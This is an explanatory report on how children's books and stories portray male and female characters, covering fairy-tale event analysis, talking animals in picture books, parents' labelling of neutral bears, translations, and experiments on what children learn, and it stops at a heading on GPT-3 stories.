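The math result needs care. Picture books rarely use words like "algebra", so the researchers chose simpler ones for their "math" list: "numbers", "count", "sort", "size", "shapes" and "different". A tendency for "size" and "different" to appear in contexts typical of "he" is much weaker than a message that boys are better at math. The test is also relative, so it could come out positive just because girls in the books read a lot. The language and art tests are not independent, since they share all six math words as well as "books" and "story". The finding about family and careers doesn't have these problems, and it agrees with DeWitt's hand count of parents.

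### What happens to heroes and heroines in fairy tales

Averages over words ignore who does what to whom. Toro Isaza, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Fairy Tales Fair?*, built software to recover this from 278 fairy tales, mostly from northern and western Europe but also from China, Japan and Native American peoples. It works in five steps:

1. One program finds the characters and links each pronoun to the character it stands for.
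2. The software assigns a gender from those pronouns and from gendered words in the character's name, or "unknown" if there are none.
3. Another program finds the verbs along with their subjects and objects. In "the witch locked up the boy", the witch is the agent of the event and the boy is the patient, the one it happens to.
4. A filter removes events that matter little to the plot. It favors verbs that are unusually frequent in that particular story.
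5. A third program estimates, for two events at a time, which came first. The software combines these estimates into a chain of events for each character, and falls back on the order in the text where they don't settle the matter.

People checked the software's output on a sample of 188 sentences. It identified gender correctly 97 percent of the time, linked characters to the right events 87 percent of the time, and identified the important events 73 percent of the time. Its order of events matched human judgment almost perfectly, but ordering events is easier in fairy tales than in most fiction because fairy tales usually tell them in sequence.

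The researchers sorted the verbs into types, such as cooking or killing, and ended up with 33,577 events. Male characters took part in 69 percent of them, so a plain count would show male characters doing more of almost everything. To correct for this, the researchers used an odds ratio, which compares how common an activity is among each sex's events.

In the example below, the totals come from the study but the cooking counts are invented.

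| | Cooking | Other events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female characters | 56 | 10,353 | 10,409 |
| Male characters | 44 | 23,124 | 23,168 |

The odds of cooking are the number of cooking events divided by the number of other events. Toro Isaza and colleagues first add 0.5 to each count, which avoids dividing by zero when one sex never does something:

- female odds: 56.5 / 10,353.5 = 0.00546
- male odds: 44.5 / 23,124.5 = 0.00192
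- odds ratio: 0.00546 / 0.00192 = 2.8

Cooking is thus about 2.8 times as prominent among female characters' events as among male characters' events, even though female characters cook only slightly more often in total. The study's actual ratio for cooking was 2.9.

To see whether a ratio could be due to chance, the researchers drew 278 stories at random from the collection, allowing repeats, and recalculated the ratio. They did this 1,000 times and counted the difference as significant if the middle 95 percent of the results lay on the same side of 1. Drawing whole stories makes sense because events in the same story depend on each other, and a single story about a cook could otherwise look like a general pattern.

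Of the 257 combinations of event type and role (agent or patient) tested, about 64 differed significantly between male and female characters, with 14 percent of all combinations leaning toward males and 11 percent toward females. If there were no real differences, about 13 would still appear significant by chance, so most of the differences found are probably real, but some are not.

Many of the differences in what male and female characters do follow traditional gender roles. Grooming was skewed toward female characters by a ratio of 5.0, and cleaning by 3.9. Killing was skewed toward male characters by a ratio of 6.6, and male characters also succeeded and failed more often. Female characters were about three times as likely as male characters to be the object of verbs like "marry" and "love".

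Other results went against the stereotype. Male characters did more of the helping, often for a parent or for someone on a quest. Defying authority had the largest ratio toward female characters, nearly 7. Many tales with a heroine begin with her disobeying her parents, including the Japanese "The Bamboo Cutter and the Moon Child". However, the whole collection contained only 21 acts of defiance, and the 95 percent interval for the ratio runs from 2 to 24.

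The largest ratios toward males are also uncertain. The ratio for fighting in battles was 8.5, but there were only 14 such events. Nine male fighters and no female ones would give that ratio, and the added 0.5 would largely determine it. The ratio for being tempted is also 8.5, which falls outside its published interval of 3.0 to 7.9 and suggests a problem in the calculation. The direction of these differences is therefore more reliable than their size.

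An odds ratio also does not measure how often a child will come across something. Male characters have 2.2 times as many events as female characters, so a ratio of 2.2 toward females means that equal numbers of men and women do the action. Hugging and kissing had a ratio of 1.8 toward women as agents. If men's share of agents is similar to their share of all events, the tales contain about five men who hug or kiss someone for every four women who do. The same calculation for killing gives about 15 male killers for every female one.

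In the event chains, taking, giving and getting things was about equally prominent for both sexes, but the surrounding events differed. Women were more likely to clean just before it, while men were more likely to kill or wound someone just before or after it. When the researchers divided each character's chain into thirds, the events typical of females were most common in the first third, while those typical of males were spread evenly. That would fit tales in which a heroine starts out doing housework and later moves on to other things. But most pairs of events occurred no more than 11 times, so each pair is weak evidence.

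### What word counts miss

Lewis and colleagues point out that "brave" gets the same rating in "Sally is brave" and "Sally is not brave". Irony causes the same problem. If a princess says "What a brave knight" about a man hiding behind her, "brave" and "knight" both make the book's rating more masculine, even though the joke makes fun of the stereotype.

A story can challenge a stereotype and still use words associated with it. *Brave Irene*, in which a girl carries a ball gown through a blizzard because her dressmaker mother is ill, is among the 20 most feminine books in Lewis's collection. Mentions of a mother, a gown and a duchess can give such a book a feminine score, but a reader would probably remember the girl's courage. A parent who used the score to avoid stereotypes might reject a book that challenges them.

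It also matters who says a word, but the score doesn't reflect this. In *Chrysanthemum*, classmates make fun of the heroine for being named after a flower. "Flower" is one of the book's most frequent words and is rated feminine, and it adds to the score whether a bully or a kind teacher says it.

The fairy tale software avoids some of these errors because it identifies who does the killing. But Toro Isaza and colleagues acknowledge that it treats events that characters only plan or imagine as if they happened. It can also miss events described indirectly, such as a kidnapping told as one character picking up another and running away. And it doesn't connect "the girl" with "Cinderella", so some of Cinderella's events are missing from her chain.

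These errors matter less in a comparison of large groups of books if they are about equally common for both sexes. But word counts could misjudge heroines more often than heroes, because modern authors who write against stereotypes have often concentrated on girls, as Diekman and Murnen's result suggests. The same caution applies to word counts of stories by language models.

### Pictures and text

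Young children look at the pictures while an adult reads, and the pictures can show a different mix of characters from the text. In *What We Teach about Race and Gender*, Adukia, Eble and colleagues (2023) compared the pictures and text of 1,130 books that had won or been finalists for 19 American children's book awards since the 1920s. They separated Newbery and Caldecott winners and honor books from books recognized by awards that focus on particular groups, such as African Americans or women and girls.

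The researchers counted gendered pronouns, words such as "queen" and "husband", first names and mentions of famous people in the text. They trained one program to find faces in the illustrations and another to classify each face as male or female. They calculated the female share for each book before averaging, so that long books wouldn't count more than short ones.

Female words made up 34 to 45 percent of gendered words in every group of books except those honored for being about females, where they made up 56 percent. The Newbery and Caldecott books had the lowest share of female words, but females were better represented in their pictures, making up 39 to 51 percent of the faces, depending on the decade. The text gradually became more balanced over the century, while the pictures stayed about the same. Adukia and colleagues suggest that authors or illustrators may add women and girls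 to the pictures without giving them much of a part in the story.

That is plausible, but errors by the software could produce the same pattern. The program that classified the faces was trained on photographs, while more than 80 percent of the images in a sample of the books were illustrations. It also had to label every face male or female, even when nothing in the image indicated the sex. Such errors push the measured share of female faces toward 50 percent. If 30 percent of the faces were female and the program was right 80 percent of the time for both sexes, it would report 38 percent (24 points from females it got right and 14 from males it got wrong). The errors would also make any change over time look smaller. But they can't be the whole explanation. The program classified 71 percent of the faces as female in the books honored for being about females, so it can tell the sexes apart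 to some extent.

Earlier hand counts give another reason for doubt. In Gooden and Gooden's sample, only the illustrations favored males, the opposite of what one would expect if illustrators were adding females for show. Both results may be right, because Gooden and Gooden's books were all picture books from the late 1990s, whereas the Newbery winners include many novels with few pictures. A hand count of the faces in a few dozen of Adukia's books would help settle the question.

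### Which books reach girls and boys

Few families choose books at random, so an average over all books can differ from what a particular child hears. To estimate which children hear which books, Lewis and colleagues collected about 470 Amazon reviews per book and counted words such as "son", "niece" and "daughter". In a review that begins "My son loves this", the son is probably the listener. About 28 percent of the reviews contained such a word. For 103 of the books, they could compare the results with a survey in which Canadian caregivers named the books they read most often to a son or daughter. The two measures agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.58.

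Books with more female characters went more often to girls, and so did books with more feminine content, even after accounting for the characters' gender. Children therefore tend to hear the stereotypes about their own sex. The audience for books about girls skewed toward girls about twice as strongly as the audience for books about boys skewed toward boys. Books whose main character had no clear gender also went more often to boys.

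Purchase records show a similar but much weaker tendency. Adukia and colleagues matched 2017–2020 sales of the award-winning books with information about the buyers. In books bought by people without children, about 39 percent of the gendered words were female. The share was 3 percentage points higher for buyers with a daughter and lower for buyers with a son. The effect may be smaller than in the reviews because many buyers have both sons and daughters, or because fewer of the prize-winning books are about girls.

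Adukia and colleagues think the sales may reflect a belief that boys should read about boys while girls can read about anyone. In that case, boys would still hear mostly about male characters even if publishers released equal numbers of books about each sex. But neither the reviews nor the sales records show whether the parent or the child picked the book.

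## Talking animals in picture books and in stories people make up

An author writing about a child in English will eventually need "he" or "she", but a bear can stay "it" or "the bear" for a whole book without seeming strange. Some people in publishing have valued animals for that reason. In the 1970s, a children's book editor told researchers that animals made the job easier: "You don't have to determine if it's a girl or boy—right?" The literary agent Marcia Wernick said in 2016 that animal characters spare authors from deciding whether someone is tall or short, black or white. Walsh, who made The Pudding's study with three colleagues, quotes both in Publishers Weekly.

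McCabe and Casey both found a wider gap between males and females among animal characters than among human ones, even though an author can easily avoid calling a bear "he". If authors regularly left an animal's sex unstated, stories about animals would have many neutral characters and perhaps a smaller gap. Animals are therefore a good place to look for authors' habits.

### Animals in popular picture books

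The Pudding's team listed picture books that have been popular in this century, using Goodreads, the New York Times bestseller list and a children's book database at Miami University. They found the ones about animals using readers' tags and GPT-4o, a language model, and then checked every book themselves. They ranked the books by their number of Goodreads ratings and took about 30 from each decade since 1950, plus a group of older ones, for a total of about 300.

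The team counted an animal if it belonged to a real species (including dinosaurs but not dragons), did something in the story and had at least one human quality, such as speech, clothes or a job. They left out animals that appear only as a group ("said the birds") and words that indicate sex, such as "hen" and "rooster".

Of the more than 800 animals, 66.1 percent were male, 31.3 percent were female and 2.6 percent were neither. That is 2.1 males for every female. Authors leave the gender open more often than the 2.6 percent suggests, because these totals omit animals that a book refers to only by a noun or a name. The bear and the hare in *But Not the Hippopotamus*, for example, would be left out. The totals also count a recurring character such as Pete the Cat once for every book he appears in.

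The Pudding's ratio of 2.1 is lower than the 3.09 that Casey and colleagues found among non-human central characters in fiction. One likely reason is that The Pudding also counted supporting characters. Walsh writes that many of the female animals were mothers in the background of stories about males. A book about a boy bear and his mother, for example, counts as one male and one female, though the hero is male.

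### Frogs, cats and ladybugs

The Pudding compared 13 kinds of animals that appeared in at least ten books each. Only birds, ducks and cats were more often female than male. Pigs, mice, rabbits, bears, monkeys, dogs, elephants, foxes, wolves and frogs were more often male, and frogs had the highest share of males.

Some of these species have few examples, so the broad pattern is more believable than the exact order. If every animal had a one-in-three chance of being female, a species with ten animals would still come out mostly female about 8 percent of the time. Other evidence supports parts of the pattern. In Canada, Elena Nicoladis and Cassandra Foursha-Stevenson asked children whether various objects and animals seemed masculine or feminine. *Kids show cultural gender bias* (Hanlon, 2012) reports that children who spoke only English called nearly everything masculine, even cows, but made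 an exception for cats and stars. Adults who answered quickly showed the same tendencies, even though they know that cows are female.

Size and strength may explain part of this. The Pudding suggests that people tend to see large, strong animals such as bears and wolves as masculine, and small, delicate ones such as birds and kittens as feminine. Children make this kind of association early. In *Bears are for boys*, children aged four, five and seven sorted objects and qualities by sex. They relied partly on who uses a thing and partly on metaphor, which links a thing to males or females through a quality they associate with that sex. Metaphors of size and strength can't explain why frogs, which are small, were most often male of all the animals.

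Other associations are accidents of history. Ladybugs were female in three of the four books that had one. The "lady" in the name is the Virgin Mary, apparently because the insect is red and Mary was pictured wearing red. A. W. Exell, who wrote a history of the insect, collected 329 names for it in 55 languages, and a quarter of them refer to Mary.

A species' usual gender can also change. Pigs in the books The Pudding analyzed were mostly male until around 2000, when several popular female pigs appeared, including Piggie in the *Elephant & Piggie* series and the heroine of *Olivia*. There are so few books per decade that a few popular ones can change the result for a species.

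### Why the books can't show much of a trend

The Pudding found no clear change over time in the overall balance of male and female animals. But its 800 animals were spread over nine periods, an average of roughly 90 each. With samples that small, a difference in the female share between two decades would have to be about 14 percentage points to be unlikely to arise by chance, and more if animals in the same book tend to share a gender. The Pudding could easily have missed a rise from 28 to 38 percent since the 1990s.

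Choosing books by their current Goodreads ratings is also a problem because the old books in the sample, like those in Casey's, are the ones that lasted. If parents gradually dropped the old books that had hardly any females, the remaining books would make the 1950s look more balanced than they were and hide any progress since then. Casey's larger sample did show the gap among non-human characters in fiction narrowing over sixty years.

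### What people write when the choice is theirs

The Pudding's team ran its river survey to see what people write when they don't have as much time to reflect as an author does. After the cover story about a 1980s study, respondents read the start of a story, such as "And then the bear said, 'I must go to the river.' Upon arriving…" They could write up to three sentences about what the bear did. Each person got one of seven animals at random, and nothing mentioned gender.

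Finkley and colleagues report that the animal was male in 39.8 percent of the 1,327 stories, female in 13.4 percent, and neutral in 46.7 percent. Most of the neutral stories repeated the noun (26 percent of all stories) or used "it" (17 percent), while only 3 percent used "they".

The table shows the four animals with a reported female share. The male figures for individual animals are the remainder after subtracting the other two figures.

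| Animal | Stories | Male | Female | Neutral | Female share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 203 | 31% | 16% | 53% | 34% |
| Rabbit | 183 | 46% | 15% | 39% | 24% |
| Dog | 189 | 44% | 13% | 43% | 22% |
| Bear | 204 | 46% | 11% | 43% | 20% |
| All seven | 1,327 | 40% | 13% | 47% | 25% |

The other three were birds, pigs and mice. Birds were neutral most often, at 64 percent. No animal, not even the cat, was more often female than male. Still, the animals ranked in nearly the same order as in the books, with cats, birds and pigs the most female of the seven in both. The differences between animals are based on few stories (33 female cats and 23 female bears), so the order in the middle could easily change in a new survey.

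The survey stories had 3.0 males for every female overall, compared with 2.1 in the picture books. But the animal in each survey story is the main character, so central characters are the fairer comparison, and Casey's ratio for those was 3.09. Her figure includes toys and vehicles, and some of the agreement may be luck. Even so, people who spent a minute writing about an animal favored males about as much as authors did when they chose a non-human main character.

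The high share of neutral stories is harder to interpret. An author who avoids "he" and "she" for thirty pages has probably done so on purpose, but someone who writes one sentence may never need a pronoun. One respondent wrote that the river had dried up and that the bear sat down and wondered what had happened to it. Only the last few words, which call the river "his favourite place", show that the bear is male. Without them, the story would have counted as neutral. Some people who wrote neutral stories probably imagined a male bear too, and some may have imagined a female one.

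The respondents were readers of The Pudding's data journalism. Of these, 578 were women, 413 were men, 46 were non-binary and 290 didn't give their gender. They were fairly young. The largest age group in the published breakdown was people in their thirties, with 347, and only 134 people said they were 50 or older. Among the authors in Casey's sample, men favored non-human males more strongly than women did. If amateurs differ in the same way, the gap would have been even larger in a survey with equal numbers of men and women. Readers of data journalism might also be quicker than most people to suspect a hidden purpose, despite the cover story, though it is unclear in which direction that would shift their answers.

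### How parents read a neutral bear

When an author leaves a character's gender open, someone else may fill it in. Young children mostly encounter picture books through an adult, who often talks about the pictures without reading the words. In *The Three Bears Are All Boys*, DeLoache, Cassidy and Carpenter (1987) recorded what mothers say when they do this.

In their first study, ten mothers looked at three books with their children, who were 18 to 38 months old. The books included 22 animals with nothing to mark them as male or female. The mothers thought the study was about play and reading in general. They gave a gender to 49 characters, and 46 of those were male, which DeLoache and colleagues report as 95 percent. One exception was a large duck with two small ones, which a mother called "Mrs. Duck".

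The 95 percent figure covers only the animals to which a mother gave a gender, although people often cite it as if mothers had called 95 percent of all the neutral animals male. Ten mothers with 22 animals each had up to 220 chances to assign a gender, and in most cases they used a neutral word or didn't mention the animal.

The second study does include the neutral answers. An artist drew bears without clothes and gave all bears of the same age group the same height, shape and face. Thirty-six mothers each went through 14 of these pictures with a child of two or three. The mothers called 51.5 percent of the bears male, 13.5 percent female and 35 percent neither. Of the bears given a gender, 21 percent were female, compared with 20 percent in The Pudding's survey almost forty years later.

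The similarity is striking because the tasks were so different. DeLoache and colleagues couldn't tell whether the mothers really saw the bears as male or were following the traditional rule that "he" can refer to anyone. The similarity suggests that the rule wasn't the main cause, since far fewer people follow it today and the gap for bears should otherwise have shrunk by 2025. The mother's intention may matter little to the child anyway. DeLoache and colleagues cite earlier research in which very few first- and third-graders understood the rule, and the children almost always took "he" to mean a boy.

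The pictures varied in ways the researchers expected to affect whether mothers called a bear male or female. A bear's expression made no difference, and mothers called 92 percent of the smiling, crying and angry bears male. They nearly always called a young bear male when it was alone, but did so much less often when an adult bear was in the picture. The labels for adult bears depended on what the adult was doing. Almost three-quarters of the labels were masculine for an adult sitting across the room, compared with about 17 percent for an adult watching closely or helping. Close, attentive adults were the only bears in the study that mothers called female more often than male. The mothers had scored high on a questionnaire about equality between the sexes, so the pattern doesn't seem to come from traditional opinions.

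DeLoache and colleagues concluded that neutral characters are counterproductive. They argued that about two-thirds of the characters in ordinary picture books were male at the time, whereas mothers referred to nearly all the neutral ones as male. The second study supports a weaker version of this. Children in it heard a bear described as female about one time in seven, while nearly a third of the animals in The Pudding's books are female. But a third of the bears stayed neutral, and the pictures had no text. Parents have less opportunity to add a "he" when they read printed sentences aloud.

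Even gender-neutral words may be associated with males. MindBlog (2025) quotes a study of 822 parent-child pairs, mostly American, in which parents described pictures of people. They used words like "kid" and "person" more often for boys and men, and words like "girl" more often for girls and women. A child who regularly hears "kid" used for boys might come to expect a boy on hearing "the kid" in a story, but the researchers measured the parents' speech, not the children's expectations.

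### How children decide for themselves

Hill and Jacobs (2019), in *The Mouse Looks Like a Boy*, studied the evidence children use when they talk about a character's gender. They read picture books aloud in two kindergarten classes of 24 children each, at a progressive school in the American Rust Belt, and recorded the conversations. Some of the books never state the main character's gender, and others have characters who defy expectations, such as a dog who wants to dance ballet. The researchers sorted 357 remarks about gender by the kind of evidence the child used. Of these, 274 were about humans and 83 were about animals or objects with human traits.

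The children used much the same evidence for human and non-human characters. Ideas about what boys and girls usually do made up 25 percent of the remarks about humans and 19 percent of those about non-humans. Physical features made up 16 and 17 percent. Clothing came up half as often for non-humans (6 percent against 12), perhaps because many animals wear none. When the children couldn't decide whether the animals in *My Friend Rabbit* were male or female, one explained that "they don't have clothes".

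The children also disagreed with each other. One said a dragon couldn't be a girl because girl dragons don't breathe smoke, and another answered that girl dragons can breathe fire too.

This study can't show how often children assume that an animal is male, because Hill and Jacobs counted the children's reasons, not their answers. It is also weak evidence that children bring up gender on their own, because the researchers had told them beforehand to think about whether each character was a boy, a girl or "not sure". However, the children went on to talk about trucks and blocks as having a gender during playtime, and still did so months later. The study is stronger evidence that they applied ideas about people to animals, so an author who chooses a bear to avoid those ideas will probably not succeed with five-year-olds.

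### Languages in which every frog has a gender

These studies were all done in English, where any animal can be called "it". In *Of mice and monsters and the masculine default*, Wijers and Mihlic (2026) looked at translations of Hungarian and Swedish children's books, and at the animals, monsters and living objects in them that had no gender in the original. Hungarian has a single pronoun for "he" and "she", so a translator into English has to choose a pronoun.

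| Translation | Characters | Male | Female | Neuter | Mixed or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungarian to English | 56 | 29 | 1 | 20 | 6 |
| Hungarian to German | 32 | 22 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Swedish to Dutch | 79 | 57 | 3 | 7 | 12 |

The only female character in the English translations was a catlike creature called Kattykit. In most of the six mixed cases, the translator began with "it" and changed to "he" as the character became more active in the story. Dutch translators did this too. In Astrid Lindgren's *Ronia, the Robber's Daughter*, a horse is first called "it" and later "he".

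German had the largest share of female characters, and grammar seems to be the reason. Every German noun is masculine, feminine or neuter, and the translators always gave unnamed characters the pronoun that matches the noun. A blackbird (*die Amsel*) became "she" and a butterfly (*der Schmetterling*) became "he". In Dutch, by contrast, most nouns belong to a common gender that no longer separates masculine from feminine, and the official rules treat "he" as the neutral choice for them. So grammatical gender can add or remove female characters, depending on the language. The samples are small, with only 12 German books, and the three sets contain different characters.

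A grammatical "she" matters only if listeners take it to mean a female animal, and German-speaking children seem to do so to some extent. In *Grammatical Gender and Inferences About Biological Properties in German-Speaking Children*, Saalbach, Imai and Schalk (2012) told five-year-olds that all "daddy animals" have something called "broma" inside, then asked whether a penguin has it. In other questions, "mommy animals" had the made-up property. The German-speaking children used the grammatical gender of the animal's name as a clue. Japanese-speaking children, whose language has no grammatical gender, reasoned differently.

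Among adults the effect of grammatical gender looks small. In *Can Gender Nouns Influence the Stereotypes of Animals?*, Neves, Costa and colleagues (2023) asked 490 visitors to a Portuguese zoo to rate how feminine an animal seemed, from 0 to 100 percent. Portuguese speakers rated the cheetah, a feminine noun in their language, 62 on average, and English speakers rated it 51. For the panda, a masculine noun, the averages were 45 and 53. The two groups didn't differ significantly on the giraffe or the polar bear. English speakers also saw the giraffe as slightly female and the polar bear as slightly male, so grammar evidently adds to the stereotypes about a species without replacing them.

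In The Pudding's English books, frogs are the animal most likely to be male. The word for "frog" is masculine in German but feminine in French and Spanish. A count of picture books written in those languages would show whether frog characters are more often female where the noun is feminine.

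## What children take from the gender of characters

Lewis and her colleagues did not directly assess how children perceive the messages about gender in the books they analyzed, according to Carnegie Mellon University. Zhou and colleagues likewise say that their codes describe the picture books, not children's responses. Casey and colleagues, however, write that the central character's gender "strongly influences young children's learning of gender stereotypes", citing one experiment.

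### Learning who an unknown activity is for

In that experiment, reported in *The effects of gendered information in stories on preschool children's development*, Seitz, Lenhart and Rübsam (2020) read 28 stories to 40 German children aged three to six. Each story was about 120 words long, had no pictures and contained an invented word for an activity or object, such as "mimoja". In half of the stories, the main character had an ordinary boy's or girl's name and did things that children associate with neither sex. In the other half, the character had an invented name, such as "Zure", and the story mentioned activities that children associate with boys or with girls. After each story, the child pointed to a picture of a boy, a girl or both to show who the unknown activity was for.

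The researchers scored "boys" as 1, "girls" as −1 and "both" as 0. The average answer was 0.51 higher after stories about a boy than after stories about a girl, equivalent to about a quarter of the answers switching from "girls" to "boys". When only the activities in the story were gendered, the difference was 0.18.

About four months later, the same children heard stories that combined the two clues, for example a girl's name with activities associated with boys. They now answered on a scale from −2 (only girls) to 2 (only boys). The published estimates imply that answers after male and female heroes differed by about 1.6 points when the activities fit the stereotype, and by about 0.5 points when they went against it. In both cases, the answers leaned toward the hero's gender.

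Girls were also more interested in the unknown activity when the hero was a girl, by 0.37 points on a five-point scale. Boys were slightly more interested when the hero was male, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance, and there were only 16 boys.

The experiment is good evidence that preschoolers use a character's gender as a clue to who an activity is for. Because "mimoja" is an invented word with no other associations, a child who hears that Max likes mimoja has little besides Max's gender to judge by. The experiment is weaker evidence of learning, because the children answered right after each story and nobody checked whether they still thought of mimoja as a boys' activity the next day.

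### Stereotypes that children already have

In *Exposure to stereotype-relevant stories shapes children's implicit gender stereotypes*, Block, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) studied a stereotype many children already hold, that math is for boys and reading is for girls. They tested 336 children aged 6 to 11 at a North American science center. Each child heard two short stories about a boy and a girl growing up. In the stereotyped version, the boys loved math, the girls loved reading, and they later found matching jobs. The reversed version swapped their interests and jobs, and a neutral version was about swimming and tennis.

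The children then pressed one of two buttons to sort pictures of boys and girls and spoken words about math and reading. Boys and math shared a button in one round, and girls and math in another. A child who sorts faster when boys and math share a button presumably associates boys with math.

The average score was 0.20 after the stereotyped stories, 0.10 after the neutral ones and 0.02 after the reversed ones, where 0 means no association. The stereotyped and reversed groups differed by 0.49 standard deviations, which means that a randomly chosen child from the stereotyped group would score higher than one from the reversed group about 64 percent of the time. The stereotyped group scored 0.30 standard deviations above the neutral group, but that comparison is less certain because the researchers tested the neutral group a few months later instead of assigning children to it at random. The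 difference between the neutral and reversed groups could be due to chance.

All three versions had equal numbers of boys and girls, so this effect comes from how the characters were portrayed rather than how many of each there were. The stories made no measurable difference to how much the children liked math or how good they thought they were at it. Two short stories doubled the average score, so the test probably picks up what a child has just heard as well as what the child has come to believe over years.

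Longer stories may affect children's beliefs more. For *Examining the impact of fiction literature on children's gender stereotypes*, Kneeskern and Reeder (2020) abridged *From the Mixed-Up Files of Mrs. Basil E. Frankweiler*, a chapter book for children aged 8 to 12, to be read aloud in four half-hour sessions. They wrote four versions, in which the hero was a boy or a girl who either fit gender stereotypes or went against them. Hearing about an unconventional hero over several sessions reduced the children's belief in stereotypes, particularly among boys who heard about an unconventional boy. If that result holds up, the most useful books for boys are those about unconventional boys, which Diekman and Murnen found to be rare even among books recommended as nonsexist.

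Segura-Nebot, de Lemus and colleagues (2025), in *Boys and girls can play*, also tested whether an effect lasts. They ran four studies, with 101, 126, 67 and 232 children, using stories that go against stereotypes. Afterward the children were more willing to say that toys and jobs suit both sexes, and in the largest study this was still true two weeks later. In one study, younger children also became less likely to exclude others from play because of their gender. The researchers recommend combining such stories with discussion. If the children in the studies also discussed the stories, the discussion may have caused part of the effect.

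### Months of reading, and what remains afterward

Older experiments varied far more in how much the children read. *Do storybooks really break children's gender stereotypes?* (Abad and Pruden, 2013) reviewed them, including the five in this table.

| Children | What they heard or read | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 2 to 5 | One book about a child of their own sex playing with a toy associated with the other sex | More play with such toys right afterward |
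| Eight preschoolers whose play was very stereotyped | Two books during a four-month study | Less stereotyped play, but only among girls |
| Aged 4 to 6 | Six books over two months, with related activities led by teachers | More jobs and activities rated as suitable for both sexes |
| First graders | Reading textbooks that treated the sexes fairly, for a school year | More activities rated as suitable for both sexes |
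| Girls in grades 4 to 7 in Zimbabwe | Life stories of women in nontraditional careers, for a year | More than 73 percent switched to a nontraditional career goal |

*Peer Toy Play as a Gateway to Children's Gender Flexibility* reports that only girls changed in the four-month study. Abad and Pruden describe the same pattern in several other studies, so the strong effect on boys that Kneeskern and Reeder found is unusual. It may be because the boys in their study heard about a boy.

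The change in Zimbabwe was large but confined to the subject of the stories. The girls still believed that some household tasks are only for men or only for women, and that married women shouldn't have jobs that keep them from their duties at home. Third and fourth graders in an American experiment similarly became more likely to say that girls could do the particular things the heroines in their stories did. A story about a female explorer may therefore change little beyond what a child thinks about explorers.

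Most of these studies tested children immediately. In one that tested preschoolers again a week later, their stereotyped thinking had declined after the stories but then returned. Abad and Pruden knew of no study that had looked for long-lasting change when they wrote their review, so Segura-Nebot's two-week result is a modest advance. Stories can teach young children things that last. Kneeskern and Reeder cite an experiment in which children still understood evolution three months after a picture book taught them about it. But few five-year-olds hear anything else about evolution, whereas they keep encountering gender stereotypes after the story ends.

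Children may also change a story as they remember it. In one study that Abad and Pruden describe, first and fourth graders retold two recorded books and altered details to fit gender stereotypes, even after the researcher had corrected them. In another, 32 preschoolers remembered more from a story that broke with stereotypes than from one that followed them, although they liked the conventional story better. *Preschool children's preferences and recall for stereotyped versus nonstereotyped stories* (1983) likewise found that children later remembered most about the stories they had liked least. These results can both be true, because a boy who wants to dance is surprising and so easy to remember, while a child who has forgotten part of the plot may fill the gap with what boys usually do.

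### Mr. Men and Little Miss

Roger Hargreaves' Mr. Men and Little Miss series seems well suited to studying this question, because the books are short, have similar plots, and show the hero's gender in the title. Psychologists have studied the books and adults' reactions to them, but not what children learn from them.

In the texts, the coders classed 44 Mr. Men as active and only 2 as passive, compared with 16 active and 17 passive Little Miss characters. The supporting characters included 239 males and 44 females, and Little Miss books had more male supporting characters (3.7 per book) than Mr. Men books did (2.5). The coders almost certainly knew a hero's gender when they judged who was passive, and they used clues such as beards and eyelashes to classify the supporting cast. The number of words the hero speaks, which takes less judgment to measure, did not differ significantly between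 the two series.

The researchers then asked 164 adults, mostly women, to rate the adjectives in the titles, without the "Mr." or "Little Miss", from 1 (feminine) to 5 (masculine). The adjectives from the Mr. Men titles averaged 2.97 and those from the Little Miss titles 2.77. The difference is small, so the adjectives alone are a weak clue to the hero's gender.

In one survey, 53 parents, nearly all of them mothers, chose which of two books they would read to their daughter after seeing only the covers. *Little Miss Brainy* received 83 percent of the choices and *Little Miss Princess* the rest. The best predictor of the choice was parents' wish to teach their daughters something particular about women. This result is hard to reconcile with the Amazon reviews that Lewis and her colleagues analyzed, in which books with more feminine content went more often to girls. Parents may describe an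 ideal in a survey but buy what their child wants. One parent who picked the princess book explained that their eldest daughter loves princesses.

### Separating the books from the child's tastes

That parent's answer illustrates the main difficulty in studying the effects of ordinary reading. Suppose a survey found that girls with many princess books hold more traditional views than girls with few. The books might have shaped those views, but girls who already like princesses also ask for such books, and parents with traditional views may buy them and pass on those views in other ways.

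Preschoolers already showed such tastes in the 1983 study. Girls liked a story best if it had a female character doing something feminine, and least if it had a male character doing something masculine. Boys had the opposite preferences. Both groups chose their second favorite by the activity rather than the character's sex. Casey and colleagues also cite research in which boys responded more favorably to books with male characters and parents believed their sons preferred such books.

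According to PsyPost's *Teens who frequently watch girlboss content exhibit lower professional sexism* (2023), teenagers who often watched series and social media posts about successful career women had less sexist views about work. But watching this content had no effect on their views four months later. Less sexist teenagers may have liked such content more to begin with, so comparing viewers with non-viewers can be misleading.

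Block and colleagues avoided the problem by assigning the stereotyped and reversed versions of their stories at random, which gives each group about the same number of princess fans. The first graders' textbooks were close to a random assignment that lasted a whole year. The children didn't pick the books, so their tastes can't explain the result, though classes with different textbooks might also have had different teachers.

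Even with random assignment, a short experiment differs from years of reading. A child who hears a story every night from age two to six hears almost 1,500 of them. Small effects could add up over that many stories, so the experiments may understate the influence of books, but a test given straight after a story may overstate it if the effects fade by the next evening. The results may also differ from those of ordinary reading because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, parents and teachers ask questions and guide the discussion as they read, which affects how children interpret a book. A researcher reading from a script usually doesn't do this.

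Books are also only part of what a child sees and hears. *Syntactic and semantic gender biases in the language on children's television* examined 98 shows from 1960 to 2018. Words for men and boys more often referred to the one who acts, and words for women and girls to the one acted upon, with no change over the period. Even all such media together may have only a modest influence. The psychologist Abigail Walsh notes in *Testing the Moderation of Gender-Typed Media Effects in Preschool-Aged Children* that, across studies, stereotyped media have had small average effects on children's attitudes.

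None of these experiments isolated the effect of hearing about more male heroes than female ones. If children link an activity to the sex of the hero who does it, as Seitz's results suggest, a shelf with two male heroes for every female one could lead them to link more activities to boys. To test this, researchers could randomly assign families sets of books with either equal numbers of male and female heroes or twice as many male heroes, then question the children months later. The same design would work for stories written by a language model, which none of these experiments set out to test.

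## Human characters in stories by language models

*Gender and Representation Bias in GPT-3 Generated Stories* (Lucy and Bamman, 2021) is an early comparison of a language model's fiction with published novels for adults. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, continued sentences from 402 contemporary English-language books, including bestsellers and Pulitzer Prize winners.

### GPT-3 and the novels it continued

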